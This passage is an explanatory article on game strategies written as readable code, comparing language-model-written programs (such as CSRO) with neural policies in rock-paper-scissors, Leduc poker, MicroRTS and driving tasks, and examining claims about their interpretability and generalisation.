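# Game-playing strategies written as readable code: what their transparency does and does not provide

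## What does it mean to write a strategy as code?

A strategy for a game is a rule that tells a player what to do in every situation that can arise. Many of the best-known game-playing systems of the past decade store that rule in a neural network, a large set of numbers (weights) that a training procedure adjusts until the network plays well. A strategy can also be source code, with conditions, loops and named quantities that a person can read. Programmers wrote such strategies by hand for decades. Since 2025 large language models have also written them for games with several players, and researchers often give readability as a main reason for using code. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a method (CSRO) in which a language model writes each new strategy as a program, and they call the results "inherently interpretable".

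Machine-learning researchers usually use "policy" for what game theorists call a "strategy". A policy maps what a player has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A code policy, or programmatic policy, is source code in a general language such as Python or in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language made for one task, such as driving a simulated car. A neural policy consists of the weights of a neural network.

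### Rock-paper-scissors and the terms of game theory

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose a move simultaneously. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The winner scores 1, the loser scores −1, and both score 0 in a draw. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. If u(π, π′) is the average score of policy π against policy π′, then u(π′, π) = −u(π, π′). *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz et al., 2023) uses a version with 1,000 rounds, so a match score lies between −1,000 and 1,000.

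A best response to a policy is a policy that earns the most against it. Against a player who always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper, which earns 1,000 points. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players pick each move with probability one third. Against such an opponent, every move wins, loses and draws equally often, so any policy scores zero on average.

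Exploitability is the amount a policy loses, on average, to its best response:

Expl(π) = the maximum of u(π′, π) over all policies π′

For the random policy it is 0. For a deterministic policy, one that always makes the same move after the same history, it is the full 1,000, because an opponent who has worked out the rule can compute every move in advance. In larger games nobody can search through all possible opponents, so researchers often report the worst result against a fixed set. That figure is only a lower bound, since an opponent outside the set may do more damage. Lanctot and colleagues used 43 programs, or bots, most of them from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. On average, a bot's worst loss to another bot was 75% of its worst loss to opponents the researchers trained specifically against it.

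A policy that no opponent can exploit may still win very little. The random bot averaged 0.2 points a match against this population, while Greenberg, which won the second competition, averaged 288 by predicting what its opponents would do.

### A policy in six lines

One obvious way to predict an opponent's next move is to count their past moves. The Python program below does this and plays whatever beats the most common one.

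```python
def policy(opponent_moves):
    """Play the move that beats the opponent's most frequent move so far."""
    counter_to = {"rock": "paper", "paper": "scissors", "scissors": "rock"}
    # Count each move. On a tie, max() keeps the move listed first above.
    commonest = max(counter_to, key=opponent_moves.count)
    return counter_to[commonest]
```

The text in triple quotation marks is the docstring, a statement of what the program is meant to do. The line that starts with # is a comment. Neither affects which move the program chooses. The third line is a table that pairs each move with the move that beats it, and the last two lines choose the move.

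Suppose the opponent plays scissors twice and then rock three times.

| Round | Rock / paper / scissors counted so far | Treated as commonest | Policy plays | Opponent plays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | rock (tie) | paper | scissors | −1 |
| 2 | 0 / 0 / 1 | scissors | rock | scissors | +1 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 / 2 | scissors | rock | rock | 0 |
| 4 | 1 / 0 / 2 | scissors | rock | rock | 0 |
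| 5 | 2 / 0 / 2 | rock (tie) | paper | rock | +1 |

The policy ends one point ahead. The docstring doesn't say how to break a tie, which matters in rounds 1 and 5. In round 1 the history is empty, so all three counts are zero. The code breaks ties by the order of the entries in the table, though that order looks like a detail of layout.

The policy also has a weakness that few people would spot on a first reading. An opponent who repeats scissors, paper, rock for the whole match wins every round. At the start of each block of three, the counts are equal, so the policy plays paper and loses to scissors. Scissors is now ahead, so it plays rock and loses to paper. Paper and scissors are now tied, and paper comes earlier in the table, so the policy plays scissors and loses to rock. The counts are then equal again, and the block repeats. Freqbot2, an existing bot related to this program, is in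 the population that Lanctot and colleagues studied. It ranks 39th of 43 and loses 999 of a possible 1,000 points to another bot.

A neural network could make exactly the same moves. Lanctot and colleagues trained networks to imitate the bots, and their design gives an idea of scale. Two layers of 64 units carry a memory from round to round, and three further layers of 64, 32 and 3 units turn that memory into a score for each move. If the input is the last pair of moves, coded as six numbers, the network has about 57,500 weights. A reader who opens the file finds tables of decimals, with no entry labelled as the count of rocks and no line for the tie-break. Working out the move in round 5 by hand would take tens of thousands of multiplications for every round. The reader could still feed in histories, note the replies, and eventually guess that the network counts. But that guess would be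 little help in predicting the network's reply to a history nobody had tried, such as a long run of ties.

### Four things that "transparent" can mean

People who call a policy transparent may mean that its source is available to anyone, or that it is readable, so someone who knows the language can say what each part does. They may also mean that a reader can work out by hand what the policy will do in a given situation, which the literature calls simulatability, or that claims about its behaviour can be checked by tests or proof.

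The competition bots show that a strategy can have one of these properties without the others. Pibot plays a fixed sequence that its programmer derived from the digits of pi. Its source can be short and clear in every line, yet hardly anyone could say what it plays in round 700 without a computer. A reader can still quickly check that it ignores its opponent. Rockbot always plays rock, so anyone who watches it for a minute can predict its moves without seeing the source. A single match is enough to show that a policy can lose 999 points, whether the policy is a program or a network. Showing that a policy can never lose more than 300 is much harder, because the claim covers every possible opponent.

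*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which helped set the vocabulary for this topic, divides transparency into three levels. Simulatability means that a person can take the whole model's input and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, which is close to what "readable" means for code. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it converges to a unique solution. Code from a language model does badly on algorithmic transparency, however plain the code is, because a neural network produced it.

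Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but human patience and memory are limited enough to keep the range narrow. He concludes from this that no class of model is inherently interpretable, not even rule-based systems or decision trees. An unwieldy enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He asks anyone who claims interpretability to define the term first.

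Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". By this definition, the same program can be interpretable to a poker player who knows Python and opaque to someone who knows neither poker nor Python. They object that researchers declare a whole class of models interpretable and then look for the best performer in it, on the principle that "you'll know it when you see it". This leaves open whether all models in the class are equally interpretable. One remedy they propose is to measure simulatability through forward simulation, in which experimenters give people an explanation and an input and ask them to predict the model's output. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, quote a definition whose sole criterion for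 interpretability is that a user can correctly and efficiently predict what the model will do.

The vocabulary is still unsettled. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three levels and calls interpretability an ill-defined concept that people often treat as a single property.

### A neural network is also a program

Writing a policy as code does not by itself make it interpretable. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) observe in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* that a neural network can be viewed as a program in a domain-specific language whose operations add layers and nodes. If someone pasted the network's 57,500 weights into a Python file and added a docstring and a few loops that multiply and sum, the result would be a code policy by any formal definition, but it would be no easier to understand than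 the original network.

The six-line counter can also be written as a network simple enough for anyone who can follow the Python to understand. The network has nine connections, each of weight 1. Three carry the opponent's move to three memory units, each of which counts how often the opponent has made a particular move. Three more carry the totals forward, and the last three connect the memory units to outputs for paper, scissors and rock. The network plays the move with the highest output, and ties go to the output listed first.

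A policy written as code can still contain the arithmetic of a neural network. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents programs that choose among scheduling rules, and calls them human-readable "and therefore more interpretable than neural policies". One of its conditions multiplies five measurements by constants such as 0.79 and −1.84, adds the results to a fixed term, and tests whether the total exceeds zero. A single artificial neuron with a threshold performs the same arithmetic. The condition may well be easy to follow, but that would be because it is short and a scheduler would recognise its inputs, not because it is written as code. The claim that readable code is therefore more interpretable needs evidence, and the paper leaves studies with human readers to future work.

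So some code policies must be understandable because of a property that not all programs share. That property might be length, names that match ideas the reader already has, or parts that make sense one at a time. Bashir and colleagues found that earlier work had seldom studied what makes programs understandable, and had often just printed a program and asserted that it was interpretable. They proposed the LINT score, which uses language models in place of human readers.

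### What researchers claim for code policies

Five advantages come up again and again. None of them follows from the format alone, so each is a claim still to be tested.

Inspection is the most basic benefit of writing a strategy as code. Hennes and colleagues write that code allows "direct inspection of an agent's strategic logic". For example, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car. The program they print for acceleration uses two of the 29 available sensors. A reader can see that from the text in a minute, but it would be hard to work out from the weights of a network. The same reader may still not be able to predict how the car will take a bend.

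One hope for strategies written as code is that a person can repair them by changing a line. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one method that produces an "interpretable and editable python program". Any text file can be edited, but a person repairing a policy also needs to foresee what the edit will do. In the rock-paper-scissors program, for example, putting the table in alphabetical order to tidy it changes the opening move from paper to scissors, and also changes the outcome of some later ties.

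Verification means proving that a policy has some property in all situations or a stated range of them. Verma and colleagues report that standard symbolic tools could check several properties of their driving programs. A tool can prove a property of a program even if nobody understands the code, and someone who understands a program well may still be unable to prove much about it.

How much compute a strategy written as code saves during play depends partly on what it is compared with. Hennes and colleagues point out that an agent that asks a language model for every move needs 1,000 model calls for one match of repeated rock-paper-scissors, whereas a finished program needs none. A small neural policy also needs none, so the saving comes from not using a language model during play.

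The most closely scrutinised claim about code policies so far is that they generalise better than neural ones to situations outside their training. In experiments by Verma and colleagues, driving programs completed laps on unfamiliar tracks where neural policies crashed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that speed was the cause. The networks lapped one training track in 54 seconds and the program in 61, and a slower car has less trouble with an unfamiliar sharp bend. They trained new networks with a reward that put half as much weight on speed along the track. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete that training track. About three quarters of those 13 also completed one unfamiliar track, and about two thirds completed another. On a second training track, only four of 15 networks succeeded,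 but all four also completed both unfamiliar tracks.

This removes much of the support for the original claim, though training the networks was not easy, since many never learned their training track. Rajabpour and colleagues think code may still have an advantage, but that researchers have tested for it on the wrong tasks. They suggest tasks that require structures networks have trouble learning, such as a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first.

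## How are code strategies made, and how well do they play?

Training improves a neural policy in small steps. After a lost game, the training procedure computes which way to move each weight to make the result slightly better, shifts all the weights that way and repeats. It can't compute such a direction for source code, where changing one word can turn a winning program into a losing one and a missing bracket stops the program from running at all. A computer searching for a good program therefore needs some other guide. Researchers have used a trained network for the program to imitate, earlier programs for it to beat and, most recently, a language model trained on a great deal of human code.

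### Copying a trained network

Verma and colleagues called their approach Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning (PIRL). The user first writes a sketch, a grammar that fixes the shape of the program and leaves gaps for conditions and numbers. For the simulated racing car, the sketch allows if-then-else statements that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller responds to the current error (the difference between a sensor reading and its target), the sum of recent errors and how fast the reading is changing.

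Their search method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), starts by training a network to drive. It records the situations that arise on a lap and the network's action in each, then looks for a program within the sketch that acts as similarly as possible. The distance to minimise is

d = the sum, over all recorded situations h, of ‖program(h) − network(h)‖

In each round, NDPS lists programs with a structure close to the current one, tunes their constants and keeps the program whose actions best match the network's. An imperfect copy soon gets into situations that the network never encountered, such as heading for a wall. So NDPS also lets the program drive, records the situations it reaches and adds them, with the network's action in each, to the examples used for matching. The search stops when the reward for a lap no longer improves.

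The resulting acceleration program sets a target engine speed of 0.44, on the sensor's scale, when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. A reader can see that the car eases off when it strays. The constants that multiply the three error terms (3.97, 0.01 and 48.79) are harder to interpret, because a numerical optimiser chose them to fit the network's behaviour. The program is also much slower than the network. On Aalborg, the harder of the two training tracks, Rajabpour and colleagues list a lap time of 2:38 for the program and 1:49 for the network.

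*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, which copies a network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. VIPER collects situations by letting the tree play, and gives more weight to those where a wrong action would lose more reward. It can estimate this loss because the network predicts the future reward of each action. The weighting lets a small tree use its few questions on the situations where the choice of action matters most. On three small tasks, including a version of the Atari game Pong that supplies positions as numbers, the trees scored as well as the networks.

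Imitation requires a good network to start from, and it suits tasks where the environment stays the same. In a game against other players, how good a policy is depends on its opponents, which can change.

### Searching a small language

MicroRTS is a simplified real-time strategy game that researchers use as a test bed. Each side gathers resources on a grid map, constructs buildings, trains fighting units and tries to destroy the other side. A policy has to give orders to many units at once. The Microlanguage is a DSL for this game, with loops over the player's units, conditions on the game state and a short list of commands. The ten lines below are a simplified example. Each unit keeps the first command it can carry out.

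```
for (Unit u) {
    u.harvest(2)
    u.train(Worker, Up, 3)
    if (HasNumberOfUnits(Barracks, 1)) then {
        u.train(Ranged, EnemyDir, 8)
    } else {
        u.build(Barracks, Left, 1)
    }
    u.attack(Closest)
}
```

Line 1 repeats everything inside the outer brackets for each unit the player owns, at every step of the game. Line 2 sends up to two workers to gather resources. Line 3 has the base train workers until there are three, and places new ones in the cell above it. Line 4 checks whether the player has a barracks. If so, line 5 has the barracks train up to eight ranged units on the side facing the enemy. If not, lines 6 and 7 have a free worker build a barracks to its left. Line 9 sends every unit still without an order to attack the closest enemy. Lines 8 and 10 close the condition and the loop.

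The order of the lines sets the priorities. If line 9 came right after line 1, every worker would attack and none would gather resources. In the program as written, the third worker builds the barracks and then, with no other order left for it, attacks the enemy alone. If it dies, the base trains a replacement, which does the same. A careful reader can work this out from the code, but would have to run the program to learn whether the early attack wins games or wastes workers.

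In *Choosing Well Your Opponents* (Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues, 2023), a computer writes policies in a domain-specific language (DSL) by hill climbing. It stores a program as a tree and replaces a randomly chosen branch with another random one that the grammar allows. For example, this might turn "Ranged" into "Heavy" or replace a whole condition. The new program then plays against a chosen set of opponents, and the search keeps it if it scores higher than the old one. Against a single strong opponent, the search often makes no progress because most small changes to a losing program leave it losing with the same score.

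A lot depends on the choice of opponents. Moraes and colleagues build on Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a loop first used with neural policies. PSRO plays a set of policies against each other and records the scores in a payoff matrix. It uses the matrix to compute a mixture, which gives each policy a probability. It then looks for a best response to the mixture, adds that response to the set and repeats the process.

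Moraes and colleagues use a toy game to show the weaknesses of several ways to choose the mixture. In the game, rangers guard the gates of a park against poachers. If each side responds only to the other's latest program, the search can cycle. With two gates, the rangers guard gate 2, the poachers attack gate 1, the rangers move to gate 1, the poachers switch to gate 2, and the rangers return to gate 2. If the rangers have to face all earlier poacher programs, they soon learn to guard both gates, but the search is slow because every candidate has to play every old opponent.

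The usual compromise is to solve the game among the existing programs and use its Nash equilibrium as the mixture of opponents. This can leave out useful opponents. In an example with five gates, one poacher program attacks gates 1, 2 and 3, and a second attacks gates 1, 2 and 5. The rangers already have a program that stops the first, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on the second. A new ranger program that guards gates 1, 2 and 5 then counts as a best response, even though it leaves gate 3 open to the first poacher program, which is still in the set.

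Local Learner, the method Moraes and colleagues propose, starts with all the old opponents and drops those the search turns out not to need. For example, once there is a ranger program that guards gates 1 and 2, one that guards only gate 2 adds nothing. In three games, including MicroRTS, Local Learner's programs were never worse than those from the other ways of choosing opponents, and often much better. In a simulated MicroRTS tournament, they had the highest average winning rate, ahead of the human-written programs that won the two latest competitions.

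In 2023, Scott Goodfriend's RAISocketAI became the first agent trained by deep reinforcement learning to win the MicroRTS competition, which human-written scripts had dominated until then. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (2024) reports that the agent also regularly beat the two previous winners in tests without the competition's performance limits. Computer-written programs and a neural network have therefore each beaten leading human-written scripts, but these results don't show which of the two is stronger.

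### Language models as authors

Someone has to design a domain-specific language (DSL) for each game, and its vocabulary limits what the search can find. Language models can write in a general language such as Python and start from what they have learned about games and programming. They can also help with searches over DSL programs. *From Code to Play* (Eberhardinger, Goodman and colleagues, 2024) mentions work on MicroRTS in which a local search found better programs, and found them sooner, when a language model wrote the starting programs.

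*Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) puts a language model inside the PSRO loop, calls the result LLM-PSRO, and tests it on Checkers. The model writes a few programs, and each pair plays 1,000 games to fill in the payoff matrix. An approximate equilibrium of the matrix defines a "Mixture Bot", which randomly picks one program before each game using the equilibrium's probabilities. The model then receives the Mixture Bot's full source code and writes several programs to try to beat it. The one with the highest win rate joins the set.

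In 20 runs of five rounds with CodeLlama-7b, a small model, the original programs made up three of the final eight, but their combined weight in the equilibrium was well below three eighths. The newer programs were therefore better than the older ones, at least against each other. Bachrach and colleagues tested no outside opponents, so we can't tell from this result how well any of the programs plays Checkers.

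Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyEvolve*, added written feedback. Their system keeps a global pool of its best programs and a local pool of drafts. Each new draft plays against the global pool. A language model then reads the draft's code and a record of the matches, lists the draft's faults and suggests repairs. Another call to a model uses this feedback to rewrite the draft, which enters the global pool once its win rate passes 60%. They tested the system on Wrestle, a game in which two balls try to push each other out of a ring. After 20 improvements, the program won all its matches against a random player and against programs written with three simpler prompting methods.

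None of those opponents was a trained network or a program written by a human expert, so this is a low bar. Lv and colleagues also call PolicyEvolve the first framework of its kind for tasks with several agents, although Local Learner had produced code policies for two-player games two years earlier. Their winning program was the longest they compared, which makes it harder to read.

### One turn of the CSRO loop

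Hennes and colleagues present CSRO as a generalisation of LLM-PSRO. It adds a step in which the model can revise a program before it joins the set, and the option to put summaries of the opponents in the prompt instead of their full code.

As an example of one turn, suppose the set for repeated rock-paper-scissors contains three programs. Rock always plays rock. Counter is the six-line program from the previous section. Cycle repeats scissors, paper, rock, which beats Counter in every round. The table gives each row's score over 1,000 rounds and includes a fourth program, Detector, which joins the set during this turn.

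| | vs Rock | vs Counter | vs Cycle | vs Detector | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1,000 | +1 | −999 | 1000/2001 | 0 |
| Counter | +1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | +1 | 1/2001 | 1000/2001 |
| Cycle | −1 | +1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 1000/2001 | 1/2001 |
| Detector | +999 | −1 | +1,000 | 0 | – | 1000/2001 |

1. CSRO plays the three programs against each other and fills in the payoff matrix.

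2. It computes the equilibrium. Rock and Cycle each get almost half the weight, and Counter gets almost none. None of the three can gain against this mixture. Counter, for instance, wins 1,000 points from Rock and loses 1,000 to Cycle, which come up equally often.

3. It assembles a prompt with the rules of the game, the form the program must take, and the code or a description of the opponents. The prompt can also ask for comments and a docstring that explain the strategy.

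4. The language model writes a candidate. Suppose this is Detector, which opens with rock. If the opponent also opened with rock, Detector plays paper from then on. Otherwise it assumes that it is facing Cycle and plays the winning reply to each move in the sequence.

5. The candidate plays against the mixture. Detector averages 999 points, close to the maximum. If the score is poor, the model may get another try.

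6. The candidate joins the set, and the next turn begins with a larger matrix.

In the new equilibrium, Rock disappears and Counter's weight rises from 1 in 2,001 to almost half. Counter gains because Detector mistakes it for Cycle and loses by one point. When the model wrote Detector, the mixture hardly ever played Counter, so there was little reason to prepare for it. The open gate in the park came about the same way.

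Hennes and colleagues tested three versions of step 5. *ZeroShot* accepts the first program the model writes. *LinearRefinement* returns a program to the model with its score if the program loses to the mixture on average, and repeats this up to ten times until the program no longer loses. This is a weaker requirement than finding a best response, because every program with weight in the equilibrium scores exactly zero against the mixture, so a copy of one would pass. *AlphaEvolve* is a large evolutionary system that keeps several groups of programs, has a language model modify the more successful ones, and keeps raising the score after the program has stopped losing.

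They also varied whether the model received its opponents' source code or descriptions of them, and whether this covered all the opponents, the five with the most weight, or only those above a minimum weight. The language model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run had 20 turns, so LinearRefinement requests at most 220 programs per run.

### Rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs

Hennes and colleagues tested the final mixture from each run against the 43 competition bots, which CSRO had not played during the search. The aggregate score is the average return minus the worst loss to any one bot, so a policy scores higher if it exploits weak opponents and lower if it is exploitable.

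| Method | Average return | Worst loss to a bot | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent, 70B | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| ContRM | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Language-model agent, 27B | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| CSRO, LinearRefinement (code of top five opponents) | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| CSRO, LinearRefinement (descriptions) | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| CSRO, ZeroShot (descriptions) | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
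| CSRO, AlphaEvolve (descriptions) | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Q-learning | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| PSRO-IMPALA | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

The language-model agents play directly instead of writing programs. In every round they predict the next moves from the match history and play the reply that beats the opponent's predicted move. The labels 27B and 70B give their size in billions of weights. ContRM is a learning method that shifts towards moves that would have done better than the ones it played in similar situations. PSRO-IMPALA is ordinary PSRO with a neural network as each best response.

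AlphaEvolve is the most powerful of the three refinement methods, but it has the lowest aggregate score of the CSRO versions in the table. Hennes and colleagues explain that it trains against a mixture of mostly strong programs, so it learns to avoid losing to strong opponents but gets little practice at taking points from weak ones. It has the smallest worst loss of the CSRO versions, but this lead is uncertain because the figures are noisy (25.2 ± 20.3, against 37.7 ± 10.6 for the best LinearRefinement version).

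The choice of opponents in the prompt greatly affected scores. LinearRefinement with source code scored 122.1 when the prompt included the top five opponents, 84.5 when it included all of them, and −125.8 when it included only those above a minimum weight. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often gives nearly all its weight to the latest program, so a minimum-weight filter can leave the model with just one opponent to prepare for. Detector has the same weakness in the example above. But when the model read descriptions and refined its programs, the top-five filter lowered the score from 67.7 to −44.3.

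All the CSRO versions in the table beat PSRO-IMPALA by a wide margin, but this shows little about neural policies in general. PSRO-IMPALA loses 109 points in an average match, while a player who picks every move at random breaks even. A network can easily represent the random policy by giving all three moves equal probability. So the result reflects a failure of this particular training procedure, even though Hennes and colleagues tried several learning rates, layer sizes and other settings. The training also started from random weights, whereas CSRO started from a language model already trained on a great deal of text about games. The two language-model agents are also neural policies, and both had higher average scores than CSRO's best version.

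Hennes and colleagues also report a much better average return, 238.3, for a single program, which would have placed it between second and third in the original competition. That program came from the best of five runs of LinearRefinement with source code and no filter. The five runs averaged 167.7, and the other four alone averaged about 150. The margin of ±20.4 given for the mean can't be the standard deviation of the runs, because five values with a standard deviation that small could not include one 70 points above their mean. Individual runs therefore vary more than the margin suggests.

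The best of the five runs was also identified by its results against the 43 bots, so part of its lead may be luck that would not carry over to new opponents. Someone who runs CSRO once should expect a result closer to 168. The headline score of 122.1 is the best of 14 configurations on the same bots, so it may also reflect some luck, though probably less.

Another doubt is how much the language model already knew, since people have been writing about the winning competition bots for more than twenty years. Hennes and colleagues accept that the training data probably contains strategies for the game, but argue that the model still has to work out a response to a specific new mixture of opponents. This describes the search fairly, but it is a weaker defence of the final test, where a program may do well because it draws on ideas from the bots it faces.

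### Poker with six cards

Leduc poker uses two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card and bets, then one shared card appears and the players bet again. A pair wins; if no one has a pair, the highest card wins. A match in these tests has 100 hands, so a player has time to learn the opponent's habits.

The test population has only three members. AlwaysCall never raises or folds, and AlwaysFold folds whenever it can. The third plays an approximate Nash equilibrium of the single hand, which Hennes and colleagues computed with CFR+, a standard solver for such games. The table shows each method's average score against each member. Every method does worst against CFR+, so its aggregate score is its average return minus its loss in the CFR+ column.

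| Method | vs CFR+ | vs AlwaysCall | vs AlwaysFold | Average return | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 | 44.9 |
| CFR+ | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| CSRO, LinearRefinement | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 | 43.8 | 34.0 |
| CSRO, ZeroShot | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 | 40.4 | 20.7 |
| PSRO-IMPALA | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 13.3 | −45.0 |

Here the programs made with stronger refinement methods rank higher. AlphaEvolve even finishes ahead of CFR+, but only because it wins 48 points more from AlwaysCall than CFR+ does. It wins less than CFR+ from AlwaysFold and loses slightly to CFR+ itself. CFR+ computes a fixed policy for a single hand and does not learn during the match, whereas the CSRO programs can detect that an opponent never folds and stop bluffing. This is a real advantage, but with only three opponents in the test, one very exploitable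 player has a large influence on the result.

Hennes and colleagues describe the loss of 4.4 as "effectively matching" the exploitability of CFR+. The comparison is too generous, because an equilibrium player doesn't try to win as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, even Rockbot breaks even against an equilibrium player, although any attentive opponent would beat it in nearly every round. Equilibrium play in poker does profit from some mistakes, so the 4.4 is informative, but an opponent built to exploit these programs might win far more.

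### Games with more to observe

In rock-paper-scissors, a CSRO program receives two words per round, its own last move and the opponent's. In Leduc poker, it receives a short labelled record of the cards, the pot and the betting so far. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in games such as Stratego or StarCraft. A player observes far more in those games, and a description of the situation and the opponents might not fit into a prompt.

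*LLM-SMAC* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer for code policies in general. It used a language model to write scripts for small StarCraft battles. The model plans the tactics in one call, turns the plan into Python in a second, and analyzes the result and suggests changes in a third. On 19 of 23 maps, the final script won at least nine of ten battles. The system never found a winning script for the other four, including one that pits five marines against six, although it succeeded with ten against eleven.

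These scripts use a software package that supplies lists of units with names and health values, so the program never has to interpret an image. Eberhardinger and colleagues similarly converted each screen into a ten-by-ten grid of words such as "brick" and "paddle" when they tested 11 language models on miniature Atari games. No model was best at all five games, and the scores depended more on the game than on model size. In both studies, people had decided in advance what the objects in the game were. Identifying those objects is a large part of the work when the input is raw.

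### Do programs cope better with new situations?

The racing-car experiments in the previous section cast doubt on the claim that code policies generalise better than neural ones. Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined two other tasks from the literature and found more mixed results.

In Karel, a simulated robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. An earlier system, LEAPS, produced programs using small grids. In some tasks, these programs still worked on 100-by-100 grids, where neural networks failed. But the programs could sense only the cells next to the robot, while one of the networks received the entire grid. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simple network with the same narrow view as the programs, plus a record of its own last action. The table gives average returns on the large grids, where 1.00 is a perfect score.

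| Task | LEAPS program | Network that sees the whole grid | Network that sees adjacent cells and its last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

When the network sees only the robot's immediate surroundings, it matches or beats the programs on every task. A robot with this narrow view can learn a rule such as "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size, whereas one that sees the whole grid can come to rely on details of the small grids. The new network's simplicity probably helped too, since a network with the same narrow view but a more elaborate memory had done poorly in the original experiments, sometimes even on the small grids.

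In the other task, a car has to leave a parking space, and the test uses tighter spaces than the training. The networks solved 86% of the training cases and 18% of the test cases, while the programs solved 26% and 16%. The programs' success rate fell less, but it started much lower, and the two did almost the same on the test. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, which none of the 15 networks did.

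Rajabpour and colleagues then built a task that should favour code. In a maze with few walls, following a wall no longer leads to the goal, and a systematic search must track the places it has not yet explored. A language model inside an evolutionary search wrote a Python program for the task after 21 rounds. The program was breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores nearby places before more distant ones, and it solved both the small and the large mazes perfectly. A network with memory scored about 0.1 on both sizes.

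The network never learned the small mazes, so its failure isn't really a failure to generalise. The Python result also comes from a single run. Breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant places in the maze while it explores, and a robot moving one cell at a time can't do that. The experiment does show that a language model can produce a complete algorithm that works at any size, where a standard training method doesn't find even a partial solution.

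All these tasks have a single agent, but in a game it is often the opponent that is unfamiliar. The best evidence on unfamiliar opponents is CSRO's test against the 43 bots. Its programs did well against opponents that were absent from the search, but so did the language-model agents and ContRM, which do not play from readable code.

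## What does a close reading of published strategies reveal?

Hennes and colleagues print two complete CSRO programs, hand-picked for their test results, in the appendix to their paper. The rock-paper-scissors program, about 340 lines long, is the one that averaged 238.3 points against the 43 competition bots. The Leduc poker program, about 410 lines long, averaged 77.8 against the three test opponents, while the mixtures from the best version of CSRO averaged 49.3.

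The paper does not mention the faults discussed below. They come from reading the two listings and working through the numbers by hand.

### When the poker bot bluffs

A player in this version of Leduc poker can fold, call or raise. A call adds no chips when there is no bet to match, and is then known as a check. A raise adds 2 chips in the first round of betting and 4 in the second, after the shared card appears.

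On each turn, the bot computes the expected value of every legal action, meaning the chips it would gain on average, and picks the highest. This takes two estimates. The first is its equity, e, which is the chance of winning if both players show their cards, with a tie worth half a win. The second is p, the probability that the opponent folds to a raise. If the pot holds P chips, matching the opponent costs c and a raise adds r, the code computes:

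fold = 0

call = e(P + c) − c

raise = pP + (1 − p)[e(P + c + 2r) − c − r]

The last formula has two parts because it covers two outcomes of a raise. If the opponent folds, the bot takes the pot. If not, both players put in more chips and the bot wins the larger pot with probability e. The formula leaves out the possibility that the opponent raises again, and the code has a comment to that effect.

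At the start of a hand, the pot holds 2 chips and there is nothing to match. A call is then worth 2e, and a raise is worth 2p + (1 − p)(6e − 2). With an equity above one half, the bot raises whatever p is. With a weaker hand, a raise is a bluff, at least in part, and it has the higher value when

p > (2 − 4e) / (4 − 6e)

| Equity | The bot bluffs if its estimate of p is above |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.471 |
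| 0.20 | 0.429 |
| 0.30 | 0.364 |
| 0.40 | 0.250 |

A Jack has a true equity of 0.30 at this point. It ties with the other Jack, and it beats a Queen or King only if the shared card is a Jack.

The bot estimates p by counting how the opponent reacts in each situation. Before it has seen a reaction, it uses 0.33. After the first, it adds one imaginary fold, one call and one raise to the real counts, so a single fold makes the estimate 2/4, or 0.50, and a single call makes it 1/4. With an equity of 0.30, the bot checks at first and bluffs after one fold. One fold is enough to make it raise in that situation with any hand that has a chance of winning, because the threshold never exceeds 0.50.

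The bot keeps separate counts for each betting situation. The opponent can face a raise from the bot in four situations in the first round and in four for each possible shared card in the second, 16 in all. If the opponent folds when the bot raises as the first player, the bot therefore does not become more likely to bluff as the second player.

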